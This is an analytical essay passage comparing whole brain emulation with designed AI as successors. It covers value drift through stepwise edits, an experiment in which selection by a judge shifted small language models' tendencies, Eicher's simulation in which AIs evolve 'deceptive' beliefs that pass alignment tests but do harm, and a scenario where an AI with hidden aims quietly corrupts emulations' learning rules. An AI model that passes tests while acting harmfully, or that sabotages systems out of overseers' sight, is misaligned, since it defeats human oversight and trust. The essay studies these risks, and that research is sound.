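In 2016 Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate, from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), the Earth as it is, the age of emulations as Hanson describes it, and the same age if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. According to Econlib, he gave 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out naturally, 5 to reaching the emulation era, and 4.9 to reaching it with biological humans going extinct a year later.

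Caplan accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". Caplan thought extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations would do nothing to make up for it. Hanson replied that even a small fall, such as from 5 to 4.9, is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge.

That is true, but Hanson's scores also imply a trade-off. Suppose a safety rule would certainly save biological humans but had some chance of preventing the emulation era altogether, which would reduce the score from 5 to 2. On his numbers, the rule would be worth adopting only if that chance were below about 3.3%, because saving biological humans adds 0.1 to the score and preventing the era subtracts 3. Most people would probably accept a much larger risk to save everyone alive.

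Hanson also argued that Caplan's horror makes sense only if beings must be made of particular kinds of atoms to matter. Caplan does doubt that emulations are people. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that Hanson assumes throughout, without saying so, that they are just as human as we are, and that a neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans. But people who don't share Caplan's doubts can still be appalled by the 4.9. Killing eight billion people who want to go on living is a terrible wrong even if every emulation is fully conscious, just as a murderer can't make up for the crime by having children.

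One of Caplan's readers asked how bad it would be if everyone woke up tomorrow as software, with their minds unchanged and cheap robot bodies available. Biological humanity would be gone, but nobody's values would have changed. Conversely, biological humans could live comfortably on their investments while the emulations around them became steadily crueler. Extinction and value drift are therefore separate losses, and Hanson's argument for tolerating drift doesn't justify extinction. In reply to another of Caplan's posts on Econlib, Hanson said that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance about humans' survival than he could give.

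### When every step is approved

Someone might defend drift without comparing it to human history, by arguing that nobody has reason to complain if each successive emulation approves of the small change it is about to undergo.

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows how small, voluntary changes in values can add up to one the original person would have rejected. Gandhi would refuse any sum to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might accept $1 million for a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might even take five such pills and plan to stop there. After the fifth, however, he would be only 95% as reluctant to kill as he was at the start, and wouldn't mind going down to 90%. If every version of him is comfortable with becoming slightly more violent, he eventually becomes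 a murderer.

The same thing can happen even if no one has a fixed tolerance for change. Suppose the claims assessor's employer offers her up to 20 edits, each of which raises her income by $1,000 a year. At first she cares as much about a dollar lost by a claimant as about a dollar of her own. Each edit lowers the value she puts on a claimant's dollar by five cents. One edit costs claimants a total of $75 a year, but the harm grows with the square of the number of edits, so all 20 cost them $30,000 a year.

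| Edits so far | Value she puts on a claimant's dollar | Yearly harm added by the next edit | How much that harm weighs with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $75 | $75 |
| 7 | $0.65 | $1,125 | $731 |
| 10 | $0.50 | $1,575 | $788 |
| 15 | $0.25 | $2,325 | $581 |
| 19 | $0.05 | $2,925 | $146 |

She never values the harm at more than $788, so if she looks only one edit ahead, she accepts every time for the extra $1,000. The original assessor would reject the final result because, by her values, the edits bring in $20,000 and do $30,000 of harm.

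By the original's values, the best plan is to take seven edits and stop, which leaves a net gain of $3,325. But after seven edits, the assessor will want an eighth. If the original foresees this and can't prevent it, she should refuse the first edit, however harmless it is. Alexander suggests committing in advance to a stopping point, for example by giving your most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if you go further. A veto held by the assessor's original saved state, like the one Bostrom and Shulman suggest, would also enforce the stopping point.

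The final assessor's approval of the edits would be very weak evidence that they weren't a mistake, because she would approve of them either way. She puts no value on a claimant's dollar, so by her standards the edits brought in $20,000 and did no harm.

The chain may be harmful even if the assessor survives it. Parfit distinguishes direct psychological links from continuity, which needs only overlapping chains of strong links. If each version keeps 95% of the links its predecessor had to the original, the twentieth has 36% of them and the hundredth has 0.6%. Continuity is unbroken, but the original has little more in common with the hundredth version than with a stranger.

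The first member of a chain can also be wrong. A slaveholder's family might come to oppose slavery over five generations, with each generation a little more doubtful than the one before. The slaveholder would have been furious at the result, and mistaken. So neither the first member's rejection nor the last member's approval shows whether a change was a loss.

### Reflection, selection and editing

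How a change in values came about may help determine whether it is a loss. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that people's values are malleable, and that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't. It also warns against blocking legitimate change, a danger for any lineage that keeps resetting itself to the same saved state.

A reasonable test is whether the person directs the change, understands it and can stop or reverse it. The bridge engineer's copy might pass. If she spends years comparing bold designs with cautious ones, argues with colleagues who disagree, and gradually comes to care more about originality, she has changed her mind much as thoughtful people do now. The defense based on approval is strongest here, because she approves after thinking about the change, not simply because the change made her approve. Hanson's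 appeal to equal treatment also applies to her.

Even if a copy of the engineer reflects carefully on her values, the original might not like the result. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay about what people would want if they became wiser and had their basic needs met, is fairly optimistic about where even a dictator's reflection would lead. But it also says that humans might diverge radically from one another as they reflect and change themselves. A hundred copies of the engineer could all think carefully and reach different conclusions.

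Selection can happen without anyone's approval, so approval can't justify it. The lawyer who insists on free evenings still wants them, even when copies of a more willing worker vastly outnumber her own. Hanson's standard might apply here, since selection among societies also shaped human values, and he welcomes stronger selection as a possible cure for cultural drift. But selection among human societies often worked through famine and conquest, which few people now defend, and Bostrom's plague example directly counters the view that the survivors must have had better values.

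An employer's editing is the hardest to defend. When the insurance company keeps its fastest edited assessor, only the company has approved the change. She may say afterwards that she is happy with it, but the company has deleted the copies that might have complained. The closest human parallels are indoctrination and forced drugging, which people don't accept as a normal way for values to change between generations.

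Real cases would often mix these routes. An assessor might read everything known about an edit, think it over for a subjective month and then ask for it. But if her pay will no longer cover her hardware unless she agrees, her approval is mainly evidence that she wants to go on living.

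## Whether descent through emulations is safer than building AI

Even if emulations' values drift badly, emulations might still be better successors than AI that people design and train without copying anyone's brain. The comparison depends on whose values start closer to ours, whose values change faster, and what each kind of mind builds.

### Starting values

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examines three reasons to think emulation would be safer than AI, and finds problems with all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes the argument. One reason is that we already know how people behave, so the employer of an emulated accountant could expect her to get tired, make mistakes and resent unfair treatment. Bostrom replies that we would know much less about a modified emulation, and that developers could design AI to be easy to understand.

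Another reason emulations might be safer is that they would inherit human values. Bostrom thinks preserving those values might take a more exact emulation than making a useful worker would. He also points out that humans are often not very nice. One participant in the reading group suggested learning from elephants, which are intelligent and neither hunt nor wage war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

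The remaining reason is that emulations might take longer than AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They might need so much computing power that few could run at first, and they might only be faster and more numerous than people, not cleverer. Bostrom isn't convinced that the change would be slower. A slower change would give people more time to stay in control, but it would also give rival powers more time to emerge, which he considers dangerous.

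*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) gives more weight to inherited values. The developers of an AI must learn how to give it any chosen goal, and then how to specify things like fairness and happiness in terms it can use. A faithful emulation of a decent person needs neither step. Brains also tolerate small faults, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. Even if an emulation turned out badly, it would at first be one more dangerous person, and none of the world's billions of people has taken over.

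Language models have since made part of the AI developers' task easier. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, points out that models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of human values. Such a model can explain why it would be unfair to reject a widow's insurance claim on a technicality, but that doesn't show whether it would act on the explanation when nobody was checking.

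The memo still gives reasons to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have put far more work into shaping and testing the model. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person also might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced.

Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Societies need locks and police because most people put themselves first, even though nearly everyone has some conscience. A fully aligned agent would want nothing for itself and would protect itself only to keep helping others. No human comes close to that standard, not even a good parent.

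Ordinary laws restrain selfish people because nobody is far more capable than everyone else. Dearnaley doubts that people whose intelligence differed by more than a factor of two or three could share a society without the smartest exploiting the rest, unless an even smarter and fully aligned AI enforced the law. A decent upload who had made herself superhuman would be as helpless as a biological human against a tyrant who had enhanced himself ten times further. Dearnaley therefore considers uploading more dangerous than AI if uploading comes before anyone has learned to align AI, and expects most uploads to be among the victims.

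This is a strong argument against letting uploads enhance themselves without limit, but a weaker one against emulation itself. An unmodified copy of a bridge engineer, run at human speed, is no harder to police than the engineer. Dearnaley also compares an upload with an ideal AI, when the practical alternative is whatever AI people manage to build. An upload that cares even a little about its original, as the essay on upload sufficiency expects, is better than a system indifferent to everyone.

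A reader of Dearnaley's essay suggested editing an emulation until it was better aligned than a person. The reader thought this might be easier than aligning an unfamiliar artificial network, because a laboratory would have full access to every cell. The reader called the idea dystopian but would accept it to save humanity. Editing would also remove much of the reason for using an emulation, because the editors would still have to work out which values to install and check that they had succeeded.

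A faithful, unedited copy of a decent person seems to me a better starting point than an AI whose motives nobody can check. That advantage shrinks as developers take more shortcuts in the emulation and as people get better at telling what AI systems are trying to do.

### How fast AI systems' values can drift

AI developers already copy, edit and select their systems. They often make a new model by training an old one further, sometimes on answers that one AI wrote and another chose. The Price equation applies to these models as well as to emulations.

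A researcher tested this on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first trained each model to have a strong tendency, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure computer code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every question, a judge picked the two it preferred, and the researcher trained the model on those two. The researcher then measured the tendency again with new questions, for example by counting how often the model chose the risky gamble.

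Two measurements predicted how far the judge's choices would push the model. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores on the tendency, and "agreement" is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences:

change in one round ≈ spread × agreement

If the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5, a model that chose the risky gamble half the time should choose it about 70% of the time after one round. This calculation is the selection term of the Price equation in a different form. It needs no extra multiplier because the best two of six random draws from a bell curve average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one.

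Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the chosen answers differed from the average answer. After training, the model's score was close to the average of the chosen answers, with a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. So inheritance was nearly complete, as it is for copied emulations but not for the foxes.

The models' scores changed a lot, moving by 0.43 on average by the end of a run, which usually took only a few rounds. A forecast based on the first round missed the final score by only 0.12. Most of the change came early, and in one case it stopped because the model's answers had become too alike. Adding answers from an earlier version of the model made them more varied, and the score began to change again. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some scores rose and others fell, so two companies could use the same training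 method and end up with AI systems that have different values.

The experiment used small models with recently trained tendencies, which may be much shallower than an adult's values. It is better evidence that selection can change an AI quickly than that it would change every AI this much.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, looks at whole populations. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a score on an alignment test and a true effect on the world. AIs with better test scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does well on the test but harm in the world. If test scores and true effects follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

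1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% if the tests are uninformative, 17% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if it is 0.8. In the simplest simulations, selecting with uninformative tests raised the share to about 35%, since half the beliefs that scored well were harmful. Perfect tests reduced it to zero. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled.

Another version drew beliefs from three clusters, one beneficial, one roughly neutral and one deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Part of that increase arose because Eicher also counts a belief from the neutral cluster as deceptive if it happens to pass tests and do harm. When Eicher let descendants pick up random new beliefs, strong selection raised test scores from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the AIs' true value was slightly worse than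 under weak selection.

Some obvious remedies didn't work alone. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value. Evaluators who gradually improved at recognizing harm cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points, but they also lowered the AIs' test scores, which a company competing for customers might not accept. Combining adaptive tests, improving evaluators and random new beliefs cut the deceptive share by 9 points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

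This model applies to emulations as well as AI. An insurance company that tests edited copies of its claims assessor in staged situations would face the same problem, and the result would again depend mostly on how well the tests predict behavior outside them. Emulations have an advantage if psychologists can understand them better than an AI, but that advantage could be offset if engineers can inspect an AI better than an emulated brain.

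### Do emulations drift less, or only start closer?

Whether emulations would drift more than AI depends on whether the cause is experience, selection or editing. Experience should change emulations more than it changes AI. An emulation that can learn keeps changing as long as it runs, as people do throughout adulthood. Today's language models mostly don't learn permanently while in use, so a new conversation normally starts from the same trained state. In effect, their developers already use Shulman's method of resetting copies to a saved state. An AI with a lasting memory would lose some of that stability.

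Selection should work similarly on emulations and AIs, because owners will keep whichever minds perform best. But emulations start with less variety if employers scan only a few hundred people, and this limits how far selection among exact copies can go. AI developers can generate new variety whenever they like.

Editing probably changes AI systems more than it changes emulations. Developers retrain language models routinely, whereas nobody knows how to edit a human brain reliably. If brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks, an emulation's values are hard to change, both for its owner and for anyone trying to improve them. An AI's values are easier to damage but also easier to repair. In one of the language-model runs, a score rose close to its maximum, and the researcher reversed the rise by switching to a judge that always favored the safer gamble.

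Emulations start closer to human values than AI does, and they may resist deliberate changes better, but they don't clearly drift less. A carefully tested AI that its developers never retrain could drift less than an emulation with centuries of experience. This stability would be good only if the developers had chosen the AI's values well.

### The second transition

Emulations might not be the last step, because emulated researchers could go on to build AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman. They argue that a world of emulations is unstable, since simulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones, and that it would eventually lead to permanent totalitarianism, human extinction, or self-improving AI, controlled or uncontrolled. They think that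 passing through emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome.

Their main reason is that fast emulations could get more work done during a project's lead over its rivals. Salamon estimates that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leading emulation project had the same lead and its emulated researchers ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on AI safety before a rival caught up. Their employer could test them repeatedly from a saved state and confine them to carefully designed roles, though Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this.

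Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to emulated researchers who run faster than humans. Salamon quotes Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. To researchers running at 1,000 times human speed, 18 months would feel like 1,500 years. They would gain less time if emulated engineers also sped up computer progress by designing better chips.

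Value drift is another difficulty. Under the random walk used earlier to illustrate resets, researchers who worked for 4,000 years without a reset would typically end up 6.3 standard deviations from where they began. Even if drift leveled off long before that, the people who finished the AI might no longer hold the values they were chosen for. Regular resets would help, but the team would then have to pass on everything it learned in writing.

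Present hardware would give a much shorter lead. The 2026 memo estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed, because its chips must exchange signals after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to take a millionth of a second, which is about as long as one round trip through the network. Each emulation would also occupy about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 would therefore run only 20 emulations.

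With a four-year lead, those 20 emulations would complete a total of 400 subjective years of work. A hundred biological researchers could do as much in the same four years at a tiny fraction of the cost. Salamon and Shulman's argument therefore requires much better hardware or a much cheaper way to emulate a brain.

Bostrom calls the arrival of AI after emulation a second transition. He expects it to be less abrupt than a direct jump to AI, because emulations would already be numerous and fast. Emulations would also be closer to the new AI in ability than humans are, which should make the AI easier to control. And the project that led in emulation might extend its lead enough to develop AI without rushing. But humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, and Bostrom isn't sure the gains would make up for the added risk.

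Eth agrees that the second transition would probably come, because the brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve an emulation. But he argues that the danger depends on who builds the AI. Emulated researchers could be smarter and faster than biological ones, and could give an AI far more examples of what people want. If they couldn't build it safely, biological researchers would be even less likely to.

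A simple calculation shows how much safer the emulations' AI would have to be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI built directly by biological humans ends in disaster. If the arrival of emulations carries a risk e, and the AI they build carries a risk a, the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − a)

| Risk from the arrival of emulations | Highest risk from their AI that keeps the total at 30% | How much they must reduce the risk from AI |
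|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | by about an eighth |
| 10% | 22% | by about a quarter |
| 20% | 12.5% | by more than half |
| 30% | 0% | completely |

If emulations are nearly as dangerous as AI, as Dearnaley might say, even very good emulated researchers can't make up for the extra risk of creating emulations first. If Eth is right that the arrival of emulations is fairly safe, those researchers need only be somewhat better than we are at building AI to make up for that risk.

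Eth gives two reasons to expect that emulations would be better than people today. Early on, the public would probably debate whom to upload, and most people would prefer someone more ethical than themselves to someone less ethical. Later, if Hanson's predictions hold, the typical emulation would be smarter, more patient, less prone to mistakes and more focused on preparing for disasters. But Eth accepts that selection for profit could outweigh the preference for ethical people. Hanson's economy is also so competitive that companies racing to build AI might neglect safety.

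The safety of emulation also depends on when it arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that it would broadly be safer sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. By the memo's estimates, all the AI computing power in the world could run about 2,000 emulations in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027. Governments could probably write laws for a few thousand emulations as the need arose. If the same technology arrived when computing power was a thousand times more plentiful, millions of emulations could be running before governments had passed any laws about them.

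Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer. Many scans would then exist by the time someone learned how to run one, so the first population of emulations would be larger. It would presumably also be more varied, making a single person's copies less likely to take over before anyone else's were running.

### Caplan's yearly risk

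Biological humans might lose everything to emulations before any second transition. Caplan calculates on Econlib that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk accumulates to around 40% per calendar year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical emulation speed, a year would include only 40 generations of 25 years each, so the risk would be 18% in one year and 33% over a two-year era.

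Hanson hopes that emulations would leave humans alone because both groups would rely on the same or closely linked legal, financial and political systems. An emulation that supported canceling humans' shares might wonder whether its own would be next. He also hopes that many emulations would keep direct social ties to humans. Those ties look like weak protection if emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, because even a short conversation with a human would be impractical. Shared systems could protect humans for much longer, since they depend on self-interest rather than affection, but this protection would fail if emulations found a way to rob humans without endangering their own property.

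The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long a safer start would keep emulations ahead of AI. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of taking everything from humans as soon as it arrives, and otherwise protects their property forever. Emulations with a 0.5% risk per generation would have a lower cumulative risk for the first 44 generations. That is about 1,100 years if they run at human speed, but only 13 months at 1,000 times human speed. The comparison favors AI because it leaves out the new risks developers would create with every version if they kept retraining their systems. But it suggests that a safe start is most valuable if emulations run slowly, or if their era is short and something safe follows it.

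### Could emulation still come first?

In late 2026, AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Language models write software and assist with research, while the best-known emulated animal is a fly that can't learn. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Max Schons released with the 2025 report on brain emulation, says only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on the problem. In the essay, as quoted in the memo, Schons tentatively expects the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows for an error of 20 to 50 years.

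*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI will match humans generally within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It notes that forecasts like Schons's are about simulating a generic brain with fixed connections, not a particular person who keeps learning. A copy with someone's values, the kind that matters here, would take longer.

AI could speed up the work enormously, but biology limits how fast it can go. The memo estimates that working out how neurons change over time would take three to twelve months, because neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. Scanning a mouse, running its emulation and comparing the two would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain would take two to four more. The whole process might take six months if everything went right the first time, but according to the memo it could easily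 take over a year. Throughout that time, AI able to direct the project would already exist, and its developers would presumably be improving it.

Unless AI progress stalls on its own, emulation could therefore come before much more powerful AI only if governments paused AI development. If a pause has the same chance of collapsing every month, as the memo assumes, the chance that it lasts long enough is

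e^(−T/M)

where T is the time needed to build an emulation and M is the average length of such a pause. With AI's help, T might be one year. A pause that lasts one year on average would then give a 37% chance of success, and one that lasts five years on average would give 82%. If the pause also banned any AI capable of helping, T might be 25 years, and the average pause would have to last over a century to give the same 82%.

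The memo estimates about a 1% chance that emulations prove useful for safety and the world also agrees to a pause. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before human-level AI arrives would produce the first emulation only about nine days sooner, because later AI could redo most of the work much faster. These figures are rough guesses, but I find it hard to think of a plausible change to them that would make a race against unrestricted AI winnable.

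Emulations built by AI may also be hard to trust. Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AI might be used to create emulations, which would then develop more advanced AI. An AI with hidden aims could introduce a small error into the emulations' learning rules, and people might not notice until the emulations' values had drifted far. If people could trust the AI not to do this, they would have less need for emulations, but they might still want them, since an AI that is safe to use in a supervised laboratory may not be safe to put in charge of anything else.

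Emulations that arrived after AI might be few. According to the memo, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. However, another estimate of the computing needed to do a brain's work is about a thousand times lower than the memo's figure for a detailed simulation. If someone achieved that saving, the cost would fall to between $8 and $40 an hour. But such a simplified copy would, according to the memo, be much less likely to develop over the years as the real person would have.

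### Would partial emulations speed up AI?

Trying to build emulations could make AI more dangerous. Salamon notes that emulation mainly requires computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI. This kind of AI, which Bostrom and Eth call neuromorphic, borrows principles from the brain without copying a person. Both consider it more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from the ground up, because it would lack the emulation's compassion and be messier than the designed AI. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply when the likeness is close enough to bring human values with it.

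*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay, argues that emulation research would probably get stuck near the bottom of that curve. Before a project could emulate a whole person, it would be able to make partial emulations, software that reproduces only some functions of a brain. AI companies could combine these parts with their own methods, and would care much more about whether the result was useful than whether it was humane. The research would then do harm until it succeeded completely, which is the least likely outcome.

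Secrecy might not keep an emulation project's findings from AI companies, because a large project needs many people, who may leave or talk. The project also couldn't easily avoid the most dangerous finding, how brains learn, which is what AI companies would most like to know. An emulation without the slow processes by which neurons learn might resemble its original for half a minute, but it couldn't form new ideas, so it would be about as useful as a language model.

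Suppose, for illustration, that AI built from scratch carries a 30% risk of disaster, the whole emulation-first path 20%, and neuromorphic AI 50%. If a push for emulation leads to either emulation or neuromorphic AI, it reduces the overall risk only if it reaches emulation more than two times in three. Eth thinks better tools could improve those odds. He proposes developing probes small enough to record activity inside living neurons, because an exact copy needs that detail and neuromorphic AI might not.

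Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that most projects aimed at emulation would probably do harm, but defends connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex, and a "steering" system that produces innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. A wiring map of the cortex would mostly record what someone has learned and reveal little about how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have already published thousands of detailed studies of small pieces of cortex, so anyone studying how it learns has plenty of data.

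The steering system, by contrast, consists of thousands of small groups of neurons, each with a particular job. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the defender of connectomics estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten more of these groups each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't show which ones produce compassion. If researchers identified those groups, developers could try to give a brain-like AI the drives that make people care about one another, and raise the lowest part of Eth's curve.

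Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for government policy in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior. Developers currently rely heavily on people's approval or disapproval of an AI's answers, which shapes how the AI behaves but may not change what it is trying to do.

The essay replies that people have often justified research that sped up AI by promising larger gains in safety, with bad results. Funders couldn't tell the good proposals from the harmful ones, so the author would now be very reluctant to trust even a convincing proposal. But the essay's argument is about projects that aim to emulate a person, and the author is much less sure about projects that only map wiring. Byrnes's case still holds for that narrower research, provided a map does reveal more about drives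 than about learning.

They also disagree about how stable an AI's values need to be. The author thinks that copying human drives would leave the hardest problem unsolved, because an AI might change its values as it thought about itself and rewrote its own mind. The reply compares such an AI to the next generation of humans. We try to raise children with good dispositions, but we don't expect to control everything they later decide, or call it a failure when we can't. Hanson makes a similar argument for accepting change among emulations. But the comparison is less comforting for a single very powerful AI, because a new generation is made up of many people who can argue with and restrain one another.
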